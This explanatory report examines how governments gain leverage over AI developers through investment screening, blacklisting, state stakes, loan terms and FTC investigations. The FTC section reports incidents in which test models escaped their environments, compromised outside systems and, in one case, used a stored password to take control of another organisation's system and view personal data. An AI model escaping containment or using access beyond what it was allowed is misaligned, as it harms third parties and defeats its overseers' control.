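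A frontier developer can often avoid such a review by giving a foreign investor no board seat, no access to technical secrets and no say in how the developer uses its technology. These limits deter investors who want influence more than those who only want a return. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Abu Dhabi took part in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, so screening has not kept foreign governments' money out of the leading developers. Because CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell how many other investors it has discouraged.

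Screening foreign investment would give officials more leverage over a developer that needed one particular foreign investor. They could slow the review without telling the developer what would speed it up. A developer with enough American investors could drop the foreign one.

### Zhipu after the blacklisting

Zhipu is a Chinese developer that now also uses the name Z.ai. On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it and nine related companies on its Entity List, a blacklist that restricts what others may supply to them. The department stated in its rule that the companies were helping to modernise China's military through advanced AI research.

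A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It needs only a majority to add a company but a unanimous vote to remove one, so any one department can block a removal. The government did not have to warn Zhipu or invite comments. Anyone who wants to supply Zhipu with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and the default is to refuse it.

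The Entity List can make it harder for a developer to raise money, although it does not itself prohibit investment. Investors may doubt that the developer can compete without American technology, or may fear that harsher sanctions will follow.

Chinese cities quickly invested in Zhipu. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan in a round led by funds linked to the city of Hangzhou, then 500 million yuan from a company owned by the city of Zhuhai and 300 million yuan from a Chengdu government fund, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Zhipu raises $257 million in state-backed funding spree*. Shanghai state funds added $140 million that summer, Caixin Global (2025) reported.

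An earlier paper, *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022), found a similar pattern in Chinese venture capital during the US-China trade war. Independent funds invested less in the industries most exposed to the dispute, partly because they saw less chance of selling their stakes at a profit. Government funds kept investing at the same rate. Foreign pressure may therefore lead a company to raise money from its own government, which US officials probably did not intend.

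The blacklisting was only one reason for the cities' interest. The Standard's *Alibaba Backed Zhipu raises 1 billion yuan as DeepSeek heats up AI* linked the March funding to the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer from Hangzhou whose low-cost model caused a sensation in January.

Private money followed on a much larger scale:

| Date | What happened | Sum or value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Last known valuation before the blacklisting | About $3 billion |
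| January 2026 | Hong Kong listing | HK$4.35 billion (about $560 million) |
| June 2026 | Market value | $128 billion |
| July 2026 | Sale of new shares | HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) |
| September 2026 | Sale of new shares and convertible bonds | About $5 billion |

Zhipu's January listing was the first anywhere by a developer of large AI models, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the company. Baker McKenzie (2026), which worked on the July sale, called it one of Hong Kong's largest technology and AI fundraisings of the year so far. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, attributed the company's opportunity partly to the market gap left by the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

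Zhipu's shares began trading at HK$116.20, reached HK$2,980 in late June and had fallen to HK$740 by 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). That was about a quarter of their peak, but still more than six times the starting price. The bonds that Zhipu announced in September paid no interest, because buyers accepted the right to convert them into shares instead. Zhipu could not have borrowed on those terms if investors had been avoiding it.

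The blacklisting may have hurt Zhipu's ability to buy computing power more than its ability to raise money. After Zhipu released its GLM-5 model in February 2026, demand nearly used up its computing capacity, and it temporarily stopped selling its main product, a subscription for programmers. The blacklisting could have contributed to the shortage, but Washington already restricted sales of the best chips to every Chinese company, and Anthropic ran short of computing power without being on any such list. In September, Zhipu's managers told investors that the new money had largely solved the problem, though they had reason to sound confident because they were selling shares and bonds at the time.

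### Manus and the limits on leaving

Since January 2025, a separate US Treasury rule has prohibited Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for military or surveillance purposes, or that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Americans must report some smaller cases. Officials don't approve deals in advance, so investors and their lawyers must decide whether the rule applies. In a December 2025 listing document published by the Hong Kong exchange, HKEX, one company barred sales of its shares to anyone the rule defines as a US person.

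Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, tried to avoid such restrictions. It makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. In spring 2025 it raised $75 million from the American venture firm Benchmark and moved its headquarters to Singapore (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around the US limits. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so the limits may not have covered it, but the move gave American investors less to worry about.

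In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, which had a Singapore address, for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials reviewed the purchase, and in March they called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then stopped them from leaving China, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026).

On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw. The commission's office for reviewing the security of foreign investments made the decision, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Crellin (2026) noted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the public statement was one line long. Chinese law treats such decisions as final, so the parties could not challenge it in court.

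Meta had already moved Manus employees into its Singapore office and had to separate them again. By June, early investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus said it would operate independently and delete some user data. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called Manus's return to independence a rare reversal of a prominent international technology deal.

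Manus had no trouble raising new money. On 8 October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent and others, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Bloomberg had reported that the round was expected to value Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid.

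While Manus's valuation doubled, its annualised revenue grew about fivefold, from about $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June. Meta paid about 20 times revenue, while the October investors paid about eight times. Investors often pay a lower multiple as a company grows, and Meta may have paid extra because it wanted the team. But the government's intervention could also explain part of the difference, since the new investors know that Beijing might block another sale to a foreign company.

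Manus's investors may have to rely on a Hong Kong listing to get their money out. The company will not start the listing process until at least 2027, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. It has considered reorganising as a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for the listing. That would bring it firmly back under the authority of the officials who stopped the Meta deal.

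## What control does a government get when it invests in or lends to a developer?

A government can also seek influence over a developer by buying shares in it, giving it a loan or grant, or promising to repay its lenders if the developer cannot. How much control the government gets depends more on the terms of the contract than on the amount of money. In 2025 the US government obtained a veto over factory closures at U.S. Steel without investing anything, while its $8.9 billion deal with the chipmaker Intel gave it almost no say in running the company.

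### How money turns into leverage

An ordinary share usually carries one vote, so an investor needs many shares to control a company. A government with a small holding has to negotiate for special rights. A board seat gives it inside information and a vote on board decisions, but the other directors can outvote its representative. A veto lets it block particular decisions even if it owns few shares. A golden share is a small or special shareholding that carries such rights out of proportion to its size.

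A lender has no vote, but it can write conditions into the loan. It might require a developer to keep a minimum amount of cash, or forbid it to sell its data centres. If the developer breaks a condition, the lender can usually demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. A government would rarely want to do that, since the developer might go bankrupt and the government might lose its money, but having the right gives it leverage to ask for something else.

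A government that pays in instalments can also threaten to stop paying. Suppose it has promised $10 billion for a data centre in four equal payments. Before the first payment, the developer can decide not to build and lose fairly little. After the second, it has a half-finished building and has probably ordered equipment for the rest, so it would lose much more if the third payment did not arrive. But by then officials have spent $5 billion, and if they stopped paying, they would have to explain the half-finished building to the public.

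The US Department of Energy used this kind of leverage on Lithium Americas, a mining company it had agreed to lend $2.26 billion. In autumn 2025, before paying the first instalment, the department renegotiated the loan and obtained the right to 5 per cent of the company and 5 per cent of its mining venture with General Motors. The department has acquired most of its shareholdings by restructuring older loans, according to *When Washington Takes a Stake*, an overview by the investment bank Jefferies.

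### What Intel gave up for $8.9 billion

Intel was waiting for money that the government had already awarded it, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. In August 2025 it agreed to give the Department of Commerce up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, in return for the remaining $8.9 billion. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to investors, says the department was willing to make the payments only if it received the shares.

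The government's 9.9 per cent stake in Intel gives it no board seat and no special right to information. The government must also vote as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters such as proposals that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. This protects Intel's managers from its other shareholders. If every shareholder votes, opponents of the board need the support of about 55.5 per cent of the other shares to reach half of all the votes.

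The government gave up some of the control it had when it invested in Intel. The deal cancelled terms on an earlier $2.2 billion grant that would have let the government reclaim money or share in profits, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). As a shareholder, the government gains if Intel does well, but it cannot demand its money back if Intel misses a target.

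One term does restrict Intel's choices. If Intel's ownership of its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, falls below 51 per cent within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government's original stake was worth $42 billion in July 2026, or about $97 a share. At that price, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $23.3 billion, and the $18.5 billion gain would come largely at the other shareholders' expense. This gives Intel's board a strong reason not to sell the foundry, although the government can't veto a sale.

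Officials have also used their influence to help Intel. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby discussed a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips. The executives had reason to take the request seriously because their companies need things from the government. If the government owned part of one AI developer, that developer's rivals might worry that officials would make similar calls to their customers.

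### What a golden share can block

The U.S. Steel arrangement gives the government far more control. In June 2025, the White House demanded a golden share as a condition of approving the company's $14.1 billion sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the resulting section of U.S. Steel's charter, which names Donald Trump and requires his written consent for a list of decisions while he is president. After that, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold the veto power.

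| Decision | Intel: 9.9% passive stake | U.S. Steel: golden share |
|---|---|---|
| Close a factory | Cannot block | Can block until June 2027 at Granite City and June 2035 elsewhere, with exceptions |
| Cut promised investment | Cannot block | Can block |
| Cut employees' base salaries | Cannot block | Can block until June 2030 |
| Buy an American competitor | Must vote with the board if shareholders vote | Can block a major purchase |
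| Cut prices | Cannot block | Can block average spot prices more than 15% below a market index |
| Move the headquarters | Cannot block | Can block |
| Sell a main part of the business | Cannot block, but gets cheap shares if Intel gives up control of its foundry | Can block the sale of a factory for as long as it can block its closure |
| Appoint a director | None | One |

Within three months, the government threatened to use the golden share. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop operations there in November but keep paying them. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Lutnick told the chief executive by phone that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this. The company reversed its decision within days. By contrast, Mallaby estimates that Intel cut about 15 per cent of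 its workforce in the year after the government became a shareholder.

In November Trump appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to U.S. Steel's board and authorized an under secretary of commerce to exercise his vetoes. Trump (2025) wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* that the golden share let the president "oversee U.S. Steel's activities". The government can therefore stop some of the company's plans, and its official on the board can learn of a plan before the company announces it.

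A golden share in an AI developer would need to cover different decisions, perhaps moving research abroad, selling the company to a foreign buyer, or releasing a model that officials considered dangerous. A veto is well suited to delaying a release because the developer can't go ahead without the government's consent. It would have been much less useful to the Department of War in its dispute with Anthropic, where the company was refusing to change its existing terms. To get "all lawful uses" through ownership, the department would have needed a board majority or a clause requiring the company to accept them.

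### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The US government has also negotiated a share of companies' sales without owning any part of them. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. Later that month the White House said that the deal was not final, and China banned the sales, according to *How Trump Sparked a New Era of State Capitalism* (Barron's).

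In December Trump announced a new version, under which Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials taxed the chips as imports. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that factories in Taiwan make the chips, which must then go to an American laboratory for testing. Nvidia pays a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the US and can then send them on to China.

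Nvidia also needs an export licence, which the government considers case by case. The January 2026 rule limits China's purchases of each chip to half the number that American customers have bought. CNAS estimated that this would allow up to 850,000 H200s, but officials can change the limit at any time. The government's leverage comes from its power to refuse a licence, and it would have that power even if it took no money.

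Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full price, the US government received about $600 million. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Chinese officials had told companies early in the year not to buy H200s "unless necessary", so Nvidia's sales depended on both the US and Chinese governments, though only the US government was earning money from them.

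### OpenAI and government backing

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could help pay for AI chips. Lenders would charge less interest and lend more against the same equipment if the government promised to cover their losses.

A loan guarantee can be valuable to a developer even if the government never pays anything. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $20 billion and would pay 9 per cent interest without a guarantee but 5 per cent with one. The guarantee saves it $800 million a year. If the developer has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and lenders would lose half their money in a default, the public takes on an average cost of $500 million a year. In most years the cost would be zero, which makes a guarantee politically easier to give than a grant.

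David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, rejected the idea the next day. He said there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Friar withdrew her remark. Sam Altman said OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, but that it had discussed guarantees for building chip factories in the United States.

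Altman was also proposing that the government own part of the leading AI companies. He had raised this privately with officials over the previous year, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and in April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund. In June Senator Bernie Sanders called for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the companies, payable in shares. Trump then said that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing".

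On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake and wanted other American developers to do the same. At the value investors put on OpenAI in March, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each American. The government's stake in Intel was worth roughly the same in July. The talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

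The timing gave people reason to question OpenAI's motives. A week earlier, the company had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Anthropic had just suspended access to its most advanced models because the government had ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals, and the government lifted those restrictions two days before the report, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). An investor in both companies told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

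Mallaby suggested that OpenAI wanted to reassure investors. If the government owned part of OpenAI, investors might expect it to give the company contracts and would be more willing to buy shares. This is plausible, because OpenAI was losing a great deal of money and would need to raise more. But Altman had argued for some kind of public fund before the June restrictions, so he did not come up with the idea in response to them.

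PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House. Anthropic had proposed giving people investment accounts, with priority for those whose jobs are most exposed to AI. These accounts would spread ownership of capital without necessarily making the government a shareholder in Anthropic. Google and Meta had not indicated that they would join OpenAI's plan for a 5 percent government stake either, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

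No agreement has become public since then. Congress would probably have to approve one, because the Intel deal relied on the CHIPS Act, which does not cover AI developers. Even the Intel stake faces a lawsuit, on the grounds that the government needed permission from Congress to become a part-owner. OpenAI has decided to delay its stock-market listing, which leaves more time for a deal but makes its shares harder to value.

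A 5 per cent stake would give the government few votes at OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. It would have even less effect at Anthropic, where the founders' company and a separate trust hold most of the power. To control either company as a shareholder, the government would need special rights like those it has at U.S. Steel, or a stake closer to the half of the voting shares that Sanders's bill seeks.

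### Small state stakes in China

Chinese officials have obtained board seats with much smaller holdings. In April 2021 an investment company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and could appoint one of its three directors. A year earlier, a similar investor had bought 1 per cent of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network, and received one of three board seats and a veto over some content decisions. In 2023 the fund backed by the internet regulator took a 1 per cent stake in an Alibaba unit.

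These stakes are in domestic subsidiaries, not in the parent companies that foreigners invest in. The state cared about the content on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. ByteDance's subsidiary held licences for Douyin, so the state could get a seat on the subsidiary's board without buying 1 per cent of the whole group. TikTok has said the stake does not apply to its international business.

It is hard to tell how much difference the government's stakes made, because a company that obeys its state-appointed director may be doing what the regulator would have made it do anyway. Chinese regulators could already order an app to remove a video, suspend it from app stores or fine its owner. A director can also object before the company publishes something, and can see internal plans that a regulator might have to request.

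City governments can want different things from an AI developer than its other state investors do. When Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu in 2025, they were probably hoping for jobs, tax revenue and a local AI industry. They might use their stakes to get Zhipu to open an office, and care less about what its models output.

In a field experiment reported in *Investing with the Government* (2024), the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked managers of Chinese venture capital and private equity funds to rate invented profiles of potential investors. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because their ratings were used to match them with real investors. On average, private managers preferred investors without government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked government investors most. The main reason seemed to be that they expected political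 interference in their decisions. The study measured managers' preferences, not what officials did after investing.

### When the regulator is also an owner

Supporters of public stakes argue that taxpayers should share the gains if they bear the risks. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals at the Council on Foreign Relations, cited Chrysler's 1980 rescue, in which the government received rights to buy the company's shares and later made a good profit on them. A grant would have exposed taxpayers to losses without giving them a share of any gains.

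Hillman said that most of the deals so far were in strategically important areas that private investors had neglected. OpenAI is more clearly strategically important than neglected, since investors promised it $122 billion in a single round. If private investors are still willing to pay for OpenAI's data centres, the best reason for a public stake is to share wealth, and a tax could do that without making the government a shareholder. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers equity to cash payouts.

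Critics worry that a government will go easy on a company it partly owns. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. The strength of that interest depends heavily on the size of the stake. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. Sanders's office valued the shares his plan would collect at $7 trillion, so the same fall across the industry would cost the public $700 billion.

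Even a small stake could matter politically, especially if the government put the shares into accounts for individual Americans, as some have suggested. Parents might blame the regulator if their children's accounts lost value after a safety ruling. The public would also have more reason to care how officials treated the companies, which could make it harder for a president to punish one over a personal or political quarrel.

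Nvidia's chip sales raise a similar conflict. The government restricts exports to China because it believes powerful chips could help the Chinese military, but it now earns more when Nvidia exports more. CNAS warned that companies could not reliably verify who would use the chips in China, and that Nvidia would push for permission to sell better ones. There is no direct evidence that the revenue has changed a licensing decision. The sums are also small for a government, and officials had other reasons to approve the sales, including Nvidia's lobbying and negotiations with Beijing.

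Government ownership can also change what a company does. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compares American banks that received government capital during the 2008 financial crisis with similar banks that applied but did not receive it. The banks that received it then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities than the others. Their official capital ratios still improved, because they took the extra risks within categories that regulators treated as equally safe. They may have expected the government to rescue them again, or felt able to take more risk because they had more capital. An AI developer with public backing might similarly order more computing power than it could pay for on its own.

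The government would then find it harder to let the developer fail. Sacks's argument that other developers would take its place is convincing when applied to models, since the Department of War moved most of its AI work away from Claude within months. But a rival could not easily take over OpenAI's debts and huge computing commitments. If OpenAI could not pay, data-centre companies, chipmakers and their lenders would bear the losses, and the government might feel obliged to rescue some of them too.

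Governments have got out of this position before. After the 2008 crisis, the United States ended up with about 60 per cent of General Motors and 92 per cent of the insurer AIG, and it sold its last shares in both within about five years. But Congress had authorised those rescues and created a special inspector general to oversee them. Roytburg put the current holdings at 30 deals, worth $26.7 billion when the government made them. They are spread across at least four agencies, with no combined public accounts. If a company is private, as OpenAI still is, there may also be no stock-market filings for outsiders to check.

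## What can government investigations and lawsuits do to a developer?

A government can demand a developer's documents and question its executives even if it owns no shares in the company and buys none of its products. The developer can bear much of the burden before any judge decides whether it broke the law. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, used these powers on Anthropic and OpenAI. A year earlier, two state attorneys general had used their authority over charities to get written safety terms from OpenAI.

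### From a first inquiry to a court order

An FTC investigation usually begins quietly, with staff reading complaints and news reports. They may also ask the company for information, which it can refuse to give at this stage. Once the company expects an investigation, however, it must keep relevant documents, because destroying them can be a crime.

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a legally enforceable request for documents or testimony before any lawsuit. The company normally has 20 days to ask the agency to narrow or withdraw it. The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring the demand and has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Courts usually do so if the subject is within the agency's authority and the request is relevant and not too burdensome. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that a company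 is obeying the law.

| Stage | What the developer must do | Main costs | What it must tell investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Keep relevant documents | Legal advice | Often nothing |
| Civil investigative demand | Hand over documents or contest the demand | Searching and reviewing files | The demand, if leaving it out would mislead them |
| Testimony | Send executives to answer under oath | Executives' time and their personal legal risk | Any important change in the risk |
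| Settlement or lawsuit | Accept terms or defend itself | Payments and new restrictions, or years in court | Important cases and likely losses |
| Order | Obey it, often for many years | Audits, reports and fines for breaches | Terms that significantly affect the business |

A publicly traded company must disclose important legal proceedings, including any it knows a government is planning. It must also record a loss in its accounts once the loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. Facebook, for example, set aside $3 billion in April 2019 for an expected FTC penalty, three months before it settled. A private company such as OpenAI does not file these disclosures, but it still cannot legally deceive the people who buy its shares.

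A rich developer can easily afford the legal fees. If 100 lawyers each worked 1,500 hours at $800 an hour, the bill would be $120 million, or 0.7 per cent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reported for Anthropic's third quarter. The same bill could ruin a start-up. A frontier developer is likely to lose more from distraction and uncertainty than from legal fees.

### Why a company may change before anyone proves anything

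Suppose a developer expects to spend D on defending a case, including the cost of distraction and delay, and thinks it has a probability p of losing L at the end. The most it should be willing to give up in a settlement is

D + p × L.

If D is $300 million, p is 20 per cent and L is $2 billion, a developer that expects to win four times out of five should still be willing to pay up to $700 million to settle, or to accept a change to its products that costs the same amount. A settlement can also include terms that a court could not order after a trial, because the company consents to them.

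A lawsuit can force a developer to change its conduct even without a settlement. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright cases brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, but had to comply until the autumn. The court had not yet decided whether OpenAI had infringed any copyrights. These were private lawsuits, but a company under government investigation has a similar duty to preserve evidence.

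Lawsuits can also discourage candor, because a developer that investigates itself thoroughly and publishes the results may give its opponents evidence. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents.

### What investigations have cost other companies

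The best evidence on investigations that end without charges comes from accounting fraud cases. In *Is "Not Guilty" the Same as "Innocent"?*, David Solomon and Eugene Soltes used confidential SEC records to study companies that were investigated but not charged. Over the year after the investigation began, the shares of companies that told investors about it did 12.7 per cent worse than the shares of those that stayed silent.

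Some of the gap may arise because companies choose whether to disclose, and those that did may have had bigger problems. Even so, executives would understandably rather say nothing. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2021), which covers every investigation the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017, found that companies initially disclosed only 19 per cent of them.

If the government does bring a case, the fine may be a small part of the loss. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin followed 585 companies that the SEC accused of misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. To estimate the loss from damaged reputation, they took the fall in each company's market value and subtracted the penalties and the part that corrected an inflated share price. The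 reputational loss came to more than 7.5 times the penalties. That estimate may be too high, because the method counts any loss they could not otherwise explain as damage to reputation.

Accounting fraud also makes investors doubt every number a company publishes, which a consumer protection case usually doesn't. When the FTC confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating Facebook's handling of personal data, the company's shares fell by about 6 per cent during the day but recovered before the market closed. They rose in July 2019 on reports of a $5 billion settlement, much as Chinese technology shares did when the investigations there ended. Investors in a large, profitable company seem to mind an unresolved investigation more than a known fine.

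### The FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House a day earlier.

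The legal basis is the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Neither definition mentions AI, and the FTC has no general power to license models or set safety standards for them.

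On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. This combination would make sense if the agency is considering a deception case, because investigators could compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff wrote after an incident. A developer that advertises its caution, as Anthropic does, has made more claims for them to check.

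Governments had real incidents to investigate. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that four of its models had broken out of their test environments and reached outside computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system, and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic told everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

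It is less clear that this broke consumer protection law. The person whose data the model viewed could not have avoided it, but the FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial and connect a failed test of an unreleased model to a business practice that harms consumers. A court might accept that connection, particularly if such incidents were common and the company knew it. The FTC can demand documents before settling the question.

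On Monday 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus became public the same day and that the company was pitching investors on one of the largest share sales in history. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received such demands but did not name them.

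OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", while news reports of the October document demands carried no statement from Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic disclosed the document demand in its prospectus and warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, though this does not mean it had agreed to change anything.

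The investigation did not stop Anthropic's share sale in November. Anthropic noted in its registration statement that it could not sell the shares until the filing took effect, so investors had time to consider the FTC's demands before paying. The price might have been higher without the investigation, but Tangermann also blamed investors' caution on a scandal at Nvidia and the election of politicians opposed to data centres.

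No lawsuit, settlement or finding of wrongdoing has become public since the October demands, and the FTC planned to send more demands to other AI organisations. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The FTC may only want evidence from METR, since *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, describes a planned request for information. But answering a 50-page demand could leave a small nonprofit less time to test models, and developers may worry that investigators will see whatever they show METR.

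### What is known about the agency's motives

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned AI companies that the people who operate "rogue" AI are responsible for it, not the tool, according to Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. He has also said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems.

Ferguson also distrusts the companies' calls for regulation. Walker reported that Ferguson said AI firms were trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. In September he questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law to agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Such agreements between rivals can raise prices or protect weak products, so a competition official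 has good reason to be suspicious of them.

The agency is also close to the White House. Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and Ferguson co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government group on AI. In early October, the group responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems and told the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately.

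None of this proves that the FTC wanted to punish Anthropic for its politics or spoil its share sale. Curi thought the administration's focus on Anthropic seemed to confirm the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. But OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day, even though it had a military contract and had offered the government a stake. The FTC was already planning to question executives in September, and Anthropic chose when to make its prospectus public. The timing could be a coincidence, or officials could have picked a day when the news would get the most attention.

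The agency chose to confirm that Anthropic's executives were on its list without naming other companies. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, though it has confirmed some that attracted great public interest, including those of Equifax and Facebook. Naming one company during its share sale could affect investors even if the demand was routine. Anthropic would need much stronger evidence, such as internal messages, to persuade a court to block the investigation as retaliation.

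### How two states got safety terms from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, and in December 2024 it announced a plan under which its nonprofit parent would have given up control of the business. State attorneys general protect charitable assets, so OpenAI had to satisfy Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based. Either could have sued to stop the change.

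A funding round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. A lawsuit that delayed the restructuring into January could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion, even if OpenAI eventually won.

In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In September the attorneys general wrote to the company about deaths linked to chatbots, including a young Californian's suicide, and told it that they expected better protection for users. They allowed the restructuring on 28 October. Jennings published her conditions in a statement of no objection, and Bonta put his in a signed memorandum of understanding. Between them, they obtained these terms:

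- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them at any time.
- When deciding safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see its information.
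- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.
- The company must keep working to reduce the risks that its products pose to teenagers and others.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

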